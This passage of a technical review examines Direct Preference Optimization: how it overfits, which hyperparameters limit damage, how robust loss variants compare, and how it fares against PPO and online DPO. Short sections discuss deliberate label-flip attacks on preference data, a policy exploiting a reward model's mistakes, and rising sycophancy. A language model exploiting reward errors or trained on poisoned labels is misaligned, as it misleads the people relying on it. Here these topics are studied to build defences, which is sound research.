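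Some loss of variety is an improvement, because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity Olmo 3 lost over the whole of its training, then repeated the measurement using only correct responses. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% remained, so most of the apparent loss there came from the model making fewer mistakes.

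### Performance in a new domain

If DPO overfits to the kind of text in its preference pairs, its gains should be smaller on other kinds of text. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by training on preference pairs from Reddit summaries and evaluating on news articles. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the dataset's human-written one.

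| Imitation training | Preference training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Reddit | None | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Reddit | DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reddit | GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news | None | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| Reddit and news | DPO on Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% |

After training on Reddit alone, the gap in win rate between Reddit and news was 31.8 points with DPO and 3.8 with GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its source domain. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, perhaps because the human-written news summaries are harder to beat. DPO also raised the win rate on news by 22 points, to within a point of GRPO's. It is hard to call DPO's wide gap a failure to generalise, because the gap reflects how much DPO gained on Reddit.

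The starting model and the data both made a large difference. Adding news to the imitation stage raised DPO's win rate on news by 10 points, even though none of the preference pairs were about news. When a larger model wrote the chosen summaries, pairs about news gave a win rate of 78.5% on news, compared with 62.9% for pairs about Reddit posts. The same model wrote the chosen summaries in both cases, so most of that difference must come from the subject and format of the text rather than the style of the summaries.

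In question answering, a judge's scores can hide a mismatch between an answer's style and its topic. Models trained on an engineering forum did about as well on cooking questions, but some answered like engineers. When a judge was instructed to penalise this, the DPO model's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The model trained only by imitation also lost three points, so DPO was not the main cause.

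### Settings that limit the damage

The number of epochs is the simplest setting to change. One pass over the data is often enough, and with a low $\beta$ it can be too much. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO performed about as well as the starting model after one epoch but much worse after more. Saving checkpoints within the first epoch therefore matters more than planning later ones. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not quite equivalent to the final model from a short run, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end.

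The learning rate can determine whether DPO helps. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of $10^{-6}$ often did substantial damage, sometimes leaving a model worse than before training, and that $10^{-7}$ was frequently best. They extended their search to lower rates because the higher ones would have unfairly disadvantaged the single-pair data. A comparison of two datasets at a single learning rate may thus measure which dataset suits that rate. The best range may also differ between model sizes. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) added settings to its common grid to cover the promising learning rates for individual Qwen3 models.

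Some tasks are much less sensitive to hyperparameters. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model was trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect one as the rejected response. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made only a modest difference. The task has just two sensible answers, so lowering the probability of the wrong label tends to raise that of the right one.

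A higher $\beta$ usually keeps the policy closer to the reference model at the end of a run, though Kruzhilov's analysis shows that it does not strictly limit the distance between them. In the table of mathematics scores above, the late decline on AIME 2024 was smaller at $\beta=10$ than at $\beta=5$. However, a policy that stays close to the reference model can still rely on surface features. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models that had moved less. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features. Win rate still rose and then fell when they added a length penalty.

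ε-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for each preference pair during training instead of keeping it fixed. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's and that ε-DPO outperformed TR-DPO at a given KL divergence. TR-DPO updates the reference model during training, and the argument for doing so is that the loss flattens as margins grow. The curvature of the loss is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Replacing the reference model with the current policy resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

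Updating the reference model also restores every pair's full gradient weight and no longer ties the policy to the original model. If the policy reaches a margin of 1.5 three times at $\beta=0.1$, and the reference is updated after each, the log-ratio gap relative to the original model is 45. Updating the reference may therefore keep training stable, but it does not by itself limit how far the model drifts.

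Early stopping can also happen pair by pair. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},$$

with a cap to prevent extreme values. The weight is meant to make old pairs stand in for fresh samples from the policy. In practice it shrinks as the responses lose probability. If the chosen response gains 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 10, the weight is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, and the pair has almost no further influence. At $\beta=0.01$, training in effect stopped at a KL divergence of about 30, without an evaluation set to determine the stopping point. The method can't tell whether that point is the best one, and it drops a pair that the policy has learned well just as readily as one where both responses have collapsed.

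### Checking a run

No single number identifies every failure, but four inexpensive checks cover most of them.

1. **Before training, test the data for surface features.** Train a simple classifier to predict the chosen response from length and formatting alone, and test it on prompts it has not seen. If it does much better than chance, change the data, since no choice of epochs or $\beta$ removes the shortcut. The sparse-autoencoder method of Bhalla and colleagues can find features that nobody thought to list. Its predictions were less accurate for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt ($R^2=0.58$), some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

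2. **Track the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately.** A moderate fall in the chosen ones is normal. If the reference model has learned to write responses like them, their average log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence, so it drops below zero as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first rose as the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only later. A steep fall in both is a reason to read what the model now writes.

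3. **Measure margins on held-out pairs, ideally from a second source as well.** If margins grow only on the training pairs, a shorter run or a lower learning rate should help. If they also grow on held-out pairs from the same source but not on pairs from elsewhere, the model has probably learned something specific to how the dataset was made.

4. **Generate responses at several checkpoints and score them with an outside measure.** Use a benchmark or a judge that had no part in labelling the data, and record response length and the refusal rate on unsafe prompts. Several samples per prompt will reveal a loss of variety. With 800 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. The best of many checkpoints is also partly lucky, and its final score should come from prompts that played no part in choosing it.

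## Which changes to the loss make DPO more robust, and to what?

Each change to the DPO loss protects against a particular failure. Some losses give the margin a finite target, some reduce the influence of wrong labels, and some limit how far the policy moves where the data contain little evidence about quality. A loss that helps with wrong labels can make margins grow faster. DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO address a separate problem, likelihood displacement, by keeping the probability of chosen responses from falling. Training on ties changes the data rather than the loss.

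One way to compare losses is by the margin that minimises each on a pair whose labels all agree. For DPO, this margin is infinite. Below, $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ is the DPO loss on one pair at margin $m$, and $\Delta=m/\beta$ is the log-ratio gap.

### Finite targets for the margin

Azar and colleagues designed IPO (identity preference optimisation) to remove the infinite optimum. Its loss is

$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

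At $\beta=0.1$ the target gap is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 150 and then stops increasing them. If the gap exceeds 5, the gradient reverses and shrinks it. The best margin, $m=\beta\Delta$, is 0.5 for every $\beta$. When a share $p$ of annotators prefers one response, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, going from 99% to 100% agreement therefore raises the best gap only from 4.9 to 5, whereas DPO's best gap rises from 46 to infinity.

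Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared DPO's loss with the squared loss on Reddit summaries, using a 770-million-parameter model. They tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with each loss and had a Gemini model judge the summaries throughout training. The quality of DPO's summaries improved for 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, quality improved at a similar rate and stayed high. By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under the squared loss. Both losses made the chosen responses less likely, but the squared loss did so much less.

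In their theory, the difference comes from curvature. They bound how far the trained policy can be from an ideal one, and the bound loosens as the loss flattens. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's had dropped to 0.0007 by the end of the run. However, the squared loss fits a less realistic model of annotators, in which the chance of preferring a response rises linearly with its score.

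IPO also handles chains of comparisons badly. Suppose that annotators prefer B to A and C to B. Training on these two pairs puts the scores of neighbouring responses one target gap apart, so A and C are 2 gaps apart. Now add the pair that the first two imply, C over A. IPO's loss on this pair is lowest when A and C are only 1 gap apart, and the best compromise puts neighbours 2/3 of a gap apart. The distance from A to C shrinks to 4/3, even though the new label agrees with the existing order. Fisch and colleagues prove the general result for longer chains. The problem matters for datasets that rank several responses to a prompt, but hardly at all for those with one pair per prompt.

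Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but treats every label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)\;=\;\ell(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

The right-hand side follows because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$. Smoothing therefore adds a penalty of $\varepsilon m$ to the loss, and the best margin is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.2 at $\varepsilon=10\%$. This finite target can still be very large. At $\beta=0.1$ it corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 22, a factor of more than three billion. Label smoothing also partly shares IPO's problem with chains. At $\varepsilon=10\%$, adding the direct comparison of A and C reduces the best margin between them from 4.4 to 3.3.

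SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has a setting called a target margin, but it does not stop there. Its loss drops the reference model and uses average log-probabilities per token:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. Take $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, and suppose the averages are −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one. The difference is 0.4 after multiplying by $\beta$. Subtracting $\gamma$ raises the gradient weight from 0.40 to 0.65, so training pushes harder on a pair that it already ranks correctly. Once the difference passes $\gamma$ the push weakens, but the loss goes on falling, and the best value is infinite as with DPO.

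Agarwal and colleagues tested removing the reference model, as SimPO does, but without SimPO's length normalisation. With the squared loss, summaries were consistently a little worse without the reference model. With the logistic loss, summaries without it were slightly better early on and worse after about 5,000 steps, by which time both versions had collapsed.

### Random label errors

A different group of methods starts from the suspicion that some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a noise-corrected version of DPO in 2024 for the case where each label has been flipped at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. The loss is

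$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}\;=\;\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Suppose 75% of people prefer a response and 10% of labels are flipped. Only 70% of the labels then favour that response, so DPO's best margin is 0.85. The corrected loss has its best margin at 1.10, which matches the true 75%.

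The formula differs from label smoothing in the sign of the last term, and so the two have opposite effects on separable pairs. The derivative of the corrected loss is

$$-\sigma(-m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which is negative at every margin. It does not even approach zero. The table gives the slopes at $\varepsilon=10\%$, where a negative number means that training still pushes the margin up.

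| Margin | DPO | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 | −0.625 |
| 2.2 | −0.100 | 0 | −0.225 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +0.093 | −0.132 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | +0.100 | −0.125 |

DPO's loss flattens out as the reward margin grows, but the loss corrected for random label errors keeps falling by at least 0.125 per unit of margin and has no lower bound. The correction therefore doesn't make DPO robust to separable data, and a developer who adopts it needs early stopping more than with standard DPO.

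The constant push is also why the method can work. If a model has learned the true preferences, its margin might be 5 on correctly labelled pairs and −5 on the 10% with flipped labels. Under DPO, each flipped pair would then have 148 times the influence of a correct one, and the flipped pairs together would outweigh the rest. Under the corrected loss, the ratio is about 8.5 to 1. Since there are nine correct pairs for each flipped one, the two groups nearly balance, and the model can keep what it has learned.

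Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take another route and reduce the influence of examples that the model strongly disagrees with. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) borrows from a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. It doesn't need pairs, only responses marked desirable or undesirable. With $u=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and equal weights on both kinds of response, the loss is

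$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(u-z_0)\big)\ \text{if desirable},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-u)\big)\ \text{if undesirable}.$$

The baseline $z_0$ roughly estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, using mismatched pairs of prompts and responses. If an update raises the probability of many responses indiscriminately, the baseline rises too, so the loss doesn't improve.

KTO's loss has no finite optimum either, but its slope shrinks as $\beta(u-z_0)$ moves away from 0 in either direction. For a desirable response, the slope is 0.25 at 0 and 0.007 at 5 or −5, whereas DPO's slope at a margin of −5 is 0.993. A mislabelled example that contradicts the rest of the data therefore has little effect under KTO. A correctly labelled but difficult example also has little effect, which is why Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may underfit.

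A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with KTO scored 53.5% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% with DPO. KTO scored 50.0% when it saw only one response from each pair. The two methods scored about the same on a broad knowledge test (58.6% for KTO and 58.2% for DPO). Every method used DPO's default learning rate unless stated otherwise, so these results show that KTO beat default DPO, not tuned DPO. In Karouzos and colleagues' runs with OLMo-3-7B, KTO also kept refusals high, while DPO did not.

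Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO when preference data have little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better otherwise. They consider most public datasets noisy. Their advice seems to conflict with the argument about infinite margins, because clean, consistent labels are the ones for which DPO has no finite optimum. Both can be right if training is short, because DPO can learn more from reliable labels in a single pass over the data, before the lack of a finite optimum causes harm.

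### Worst-case labels and deliberate attacks

Distributionally robust methods do not assume a known error rate. They minimise the worst loss that could arise if the true distribution of preferences differed from the data by a limited amount. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, let an imaginary adversary flip up to a share $\rho$ of the probability on each label. The worst case has a simple form,

$$\ell(m)+\rho\,\max(0,m),$$

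which for positive margins is identical to label smoothing. The best margin is again 2.2 at $\rho=0.1$. TPO adds two further protections, one against small changes to the prompt's internal representation and one that puts more weight on whichever group of examples has the highest loss.

In Jian and Yang's experiments, the finite margin accounts for only part of TPO's advantage over DPO. When groups, prompts and preferences all shifted at once, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a reward accuracy of 82.6% with DPO and 85.3% with the full TPO method. With only one component of TPO, its accuracy was 84.4% for protection against prompt changes, 83.2% for the margin penalty and 82.1% for group reweighting. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.4 with DPO, 77.6 with TPO at $\rho=0$ and 79.6 with TPO at $\rho=0.005$. Scores on most other benchmarks hardly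 changed.

They also tested the methods on deliberately flipped labels. When they flipped randomly chosen pairs, noise-corrected DPO was best, as expected from its derivation. When they flipped the pairs with the largest quality gaps according to a reward model, TPO overtook the other methods at high flip rates. These results measure reward accuracy, which is a weak predictor of what a model generates.

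DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, makes the adversary's power depend on how sure the annotator was. It needs a probability $q$ that the chosen response is better, for example from asking a judge model ten times. For $q$ above one half and a positive margin, its loss is

$$q\,\ell(m)+(1-q)\,\ell(-m)+\min\!\big(q,\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big)\,m.$$

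With $q=0.9$ and $\rho=0.1$, the penalty lowers the optimal margin from 2.2 to 1.4. The penalty vanishes as $q$ approaches 1, and at $q=1$ the loss is ordinary DPO, whose optimal margin is infinite. DPO-PRO therefore reduces the optimal margin on ambiguous pairs but has no effect on unanimous ones, including every pair in a dataset with a single yes-or-no label per pair.

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and flipped each preference with a probability of 0%, 30% or 60%. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

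| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO wins only in the last column, where more labels are wrong than right. On a pair whose true preference is certain, 60% flipping makes DPO's best margin −0.41, which favours the worse response. DPO-PRO's best margin at $\rho=0.1$ is zero, so it does better by learning nothing from that pair. The same caution hurts at 30% flipping, where DPO-PRO's best margin is 0.22 and DPO's is 0.85.

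The paper's main application suits the method better. The model writes rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a phone call, and a judge's opinion of such rules is uncertain. DPO scored 5,465 and the best DPO-PRO setting scored 5,797 on reward functions designed by people. But adding label noise raised DPO's score to 5,707, so other kinds of regularisation may provide some of the same advantage.

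Trim-K is a defence against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyse policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a normalising term. For these policies, swapping the labels on a pair shifts its gradient by a constant vector, $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features. The vector's length can be computed before training and is the same whichever response is labelled "chosen". Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the longest vectors and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

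In effect, it discards the pairs whose texts differ most. It still applies the plain DPO loss to the remaining pairs, and that loss has its optimum at an infinite margin. The guarantees assume that training stays in a bounded region around the reference model, so they hold only if something else limits the margins.

Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 pairs from a Reddit dataset and measured the KL divergence from a policy trained with DPO on the correct labels. When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs with the longest vectors, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to the best case for Trim-K, because it deletes the same pairs that the attacker chose. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, Trim-K with a penalty on parameter changes reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. The policies were linear models on fixed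 text embeddings, whereas a real language model changes its features as it trains.

### Pessimism, coverage and reward-model distillation

Even correctly labelled data are inadequate if they cover the wrong responses. Data have good coverage of a policy when they contain enough responses like those the policy generates to show how good those responses are. Pessimism means valuing a response less when its quality is uncertain. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and response B has an estimated reward of 1.2, give or take 1.0. Maximising the estimated reward selects B, whereas a pessimistic method compares the low ends of the two ranges, 0.9 and 0.2, and selects A.

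Pessimism is useful in practice because it reduces the coverage a method needs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover every policy it might learn. Without that coverage, it can do much worse than a well-covered policy, because a response outside the data may look good by mistake.

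Fisch and colleagues bring a separate reward model back in, without reinforcement learning. They first train the reward model $r$ on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its score differences:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\Delta\big)^2.$$

In this method, called reward-model distillation, the best margin equals the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. The margin is therefore finite whenever the scores are, and it varies from pair to pair. At $\beta=0.1$, a score difference of 0.5 gives a target gap of 5, and a difference of 3 gives a gap of 30. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same score difference. The reward model can also score responses that nobody has annotated, so developers can add pairs to widen coverage. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the best policy under this loss is the same as in RLHF.

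The pessimistic version uses several reward models, because any single one can be wrong. For each batch, the policy has to match only the reward model that it already fits best, and a penalty $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ keeps it near the reference model. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large if the policy makes any of them very unlikely. Fisch and colleagues prove that the underlying constrained problem maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across the set of reward models, so the method is pessimistic even though it uses the best-fitting model for each batch.

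They tested these methods against a length bias of known size. They relabelled all the data with a reward model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and treated its labels as correct. Under these labels, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs with a clear difference in length. From these data, they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases, from 20% to 80%.

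When the longer summary won in half of the training pairs or fewer, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best. These were the hard cases, because the training data favoured short summaries more than the "true" reward did. When longer summaries won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model was best. Adding only the KL penalty to DPO also gives a finite optimum but brought no benefit over distillation, so the protection against length bias did not come from limiting the margin.

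The ensemble seems to work because its members have different length biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble built from checkpoints of a single reward model gave no improvement. The developer therefore has to know which feature to vary. The data must also contain exceptions to the bias, because if length predicts every label, no subset with the opposite bias exists. If the longer summary wins in 20% of 30,000 pairs, those 6,000 pairs are enough for a subset of 7,500 in which the longer summary wins 80% of the time.

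On helpfulness conversations with no added bias, the gains over DPO were small. The ensemble beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, single-model distillation in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. Compared directly with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost the same share.

### Pessimism without a reward model

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds pessimism into the implicit reward. It changes that reward from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta(t+\log t)$, where $t$ is again a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For large $t$ the linear term dominates, so a much smaller rise in probability than in DPO produces a large reward margin. At $\beta=0.1$, if the rejected response's probability stays fixed, DPO has to multiply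 the chosen response's probability by $e^{50}$ to reach a margin of 5, while the chi-squared version multiplies it by about 47.

The protection is one-sided because the extra term disappears as $t$ approaches zero, so training can still reach any margin by suppressing the rejected response. The theory caps the margin, but without the cap the best margin on a unanimous pair is infinite. The guarantee also assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the data, as Barla and colleagues point out. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because its responses came from many models, including GPT-4.

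They designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation) for such data. It splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the language model on each part, with the loss $-\log\sigma(m+\lambda)$. The shift $\lambda$ lowers the margin $m$ needed for a given level of confidence, but the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows, so here too the theory imposes a cap. PEPO is pessimistic because it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, then rescales the probabilities. The following invented example leaves out a correction factor that puts the models on a common scale.

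| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Lowest | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Combined policy | 73% | 9% | 18% |

Two models give response B the highest probability, but the third model's training data included evidence against it, so PEPO gives B almost no probability. To generate a response, PEPO samples from one model and accepts the sample with a probability that depends on the lowest value among the models. It accepts 55% of samples in this example, and sampling takes longer when the models disagree more.

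Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. Its guarantee applies only when the prompts and responses come from a finite list. The summarisation experiment also illustrates a weakness, which is that random parts of one dataset share its biases. If the chosen response is always the longer one, every model learns to favour length, and their agreement looks like certainty.

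### Do the variants beat well-tuned DPO?

On ordinary data, the advantage is small when the comparison is fair. Among the experiments on summaries, those by Fisch and colleagues come closest to treating the methods equally. They tried seven values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 for every version of DPO, searched a similar range for IPO, and used validation data to choose among models. Under those conditions, distillation had a clear advantage when the data were biased, but almost none on the helpfulness data, which had no added bias.

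Agarwal and colleagues tested both losses at the same values of $\beta$, but DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest they tried, so a lower value might have suited it better. Stopping at 2,000 steps would also avoid the collapse. Their result is therefore good evidence that IPO tolerates a badly chosen stopping point, but weaker evidence that it produces a better model than DPO at its peak. IPO's win rate also rose and then fell in Rafailov and colleagues' runs, and its finite target did not prevent the rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found.

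The case for changing the loss is therefore strongest when a developer knows what is wrong with the data. Noise correction suits data with random errors at a known rate, and an ensemble suits data with a known bias, provided the ensemble varies that bias. IPO suits a run that nobody can monitor closely. The table lists the failure each method addresses.

| Method | Best margin when all labels agree | Failure it addresses | What remains |
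|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | – | All the failures below |
| IPO | 0.5 | Unbounded margins | Surface features; same target for every quality gap |
| Label smoothing | 2.2 at 10% | Unbounded margins | Surface features; large log-ratio gaps at small $\beta$ |
| SimPO | Infinite | Advantage of long responses in summed log-probabilities | Unbounded margins |
| Noise-corrected DPO | Infinite | Random label errors at a known rate | Unbounded margins, with a stronger push than DPO |
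| KTO | Infinite | Wrong or contradictory labels | Underfitting of hard but correct examples |
| TPO | 2.2 at $\rho=0.1$ | Unbounded margins; changes in prompts and groups | Random flips, where noise correction does better |
| DPO-PRO | Infinite if the judge is certain | Overconfidence on ambiguous pairs | Unanimous pairs |
| Trim-K | Infinite | Deliberate flips on very different responses | Unbounded margins; loss of clean data |
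| Distillation, one reward model | The difference in reward scores | Unbounded margins; ignored quality gaps | Errors of the reward model |
| Distillation, varied ensemble | Finite, set by the best-matching reward model and the KL penalty | A known surface feature | Features that nobody varied |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | Infinite without a cap | Large rises in probability on thin evidence | Data that other models wrote |
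| PEPO | Infinite without a cap | Uncertain responses, whoever wrote the data | Biases common to the whole dataset |

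## Is a separate reward model with reinforcement learning more robust?

Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model often does somewhat better than DPO on the same preference data, but it takes more tuning, and the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Much of the advantage comes from training on responses the policy generates during training, and DPO can also use them.

Most early comparisons use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of those that score better than expected.

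### PPO and DPO on the same data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO on safety, dialogue and programming. For safety, they started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instruction data and used preference pairs labelled for helpfulness and safety. Separate models scored the results.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Safe responses |
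|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after imitating the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Four rounds of DPO on new responses | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after imitating the dataset's safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO's safety rate depended heavily on the starting model and the data, whereas PPO's hardly changed. When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs whose two responses had the same safety label, DPO's safety rate reached 95.8%, though its answers were still less helpful than PPO's. The difference was smaller on dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties.

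The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems before this training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. But PPO's reward here came from running each program against test cases, not from a reward model. The result is therefore evidence for reinforcement learning with a reliable reward, but we can infer little from it about learned reward models.

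PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, a basic version lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Using larger batches, rescaled rewards and a slowly updated reference model raised the rate to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference on general tasks. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The table gives the average score across 11 benchmarks.

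| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but switching datasets changed the score by up to 6 points. PPO was better by an average of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but that entire lead came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO made the model much less safe. On each of the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

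### Fresh responses with the same loss

Switching from DPO to PPO changes the loss, the source of the responses and the source of the labels at the same time. Online DPO helps to separate these effects because it keeps the DPO loss but applies it to pairs that the current policy has just generated and that a reward model or judge has labelled. Iterative DPO does the same in rounds. In each round, the policy generates a new dataset, a reward model or judge labels it, and DPO updates the policy on it. The updated policy then becomes the reference model for the next round.

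Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made this comparison using IPO. A large "golden" model labelled the data and later judged the results. The offline version trained directly on the labelled pairs. The online version used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh responses. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online version generally had a higher win rate on all four datasets, and its best win rate was also higher. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so extra tuning doesn't explain the online version's advantage. Both versions eventually got worse as they moved further from the starting model.

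Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, still found a gap after tuning offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether they used all of the preference data or only a small part.

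Reinforcement learning doesn't outperform DPO in every recent comparison, though. In He and colleagues' runs, DPO did better than GRPO when the trained model stayed close to the reference model, and the two methods scored within a point of each other on Karouzos and colleagues' news summaries.

### Correcting errors outside the data

One explanation is that fresh responses can reveal mistakes that a fixed dataset cannot, because the DPO loss doesn't constrain responses outside the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate that one training step changes a response's implicit reward in proportion to how often the response appears in the data, multiplied by the difference between how often it wins its comparisons and how often the policy predicts it will. If a response wins 80% of the time and the policy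 predicts 60%, the difference is 0.2. A response with the same difference that appears ten times as often gets ten times the correction, and one that never appears gets none. This calculation leaves out the effect on similar responses, which Kim and colleagues observed in a real model.

With online sampling, responses appear in the training pairs as often as the policy generates them. In the earlier example with three responses, policy Y generated the worst response 75% of the time without any penalty from the DPO loss. If that policy generated its own training pairs, the worst response would appear in most of them and keep losing to better responses.

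Tang and colleagues tested whether having the right responses in the data is enough. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. The new model did little better than one trained on the original offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. A correction therefore seems to help most while the policy is still likely to make the mistake.

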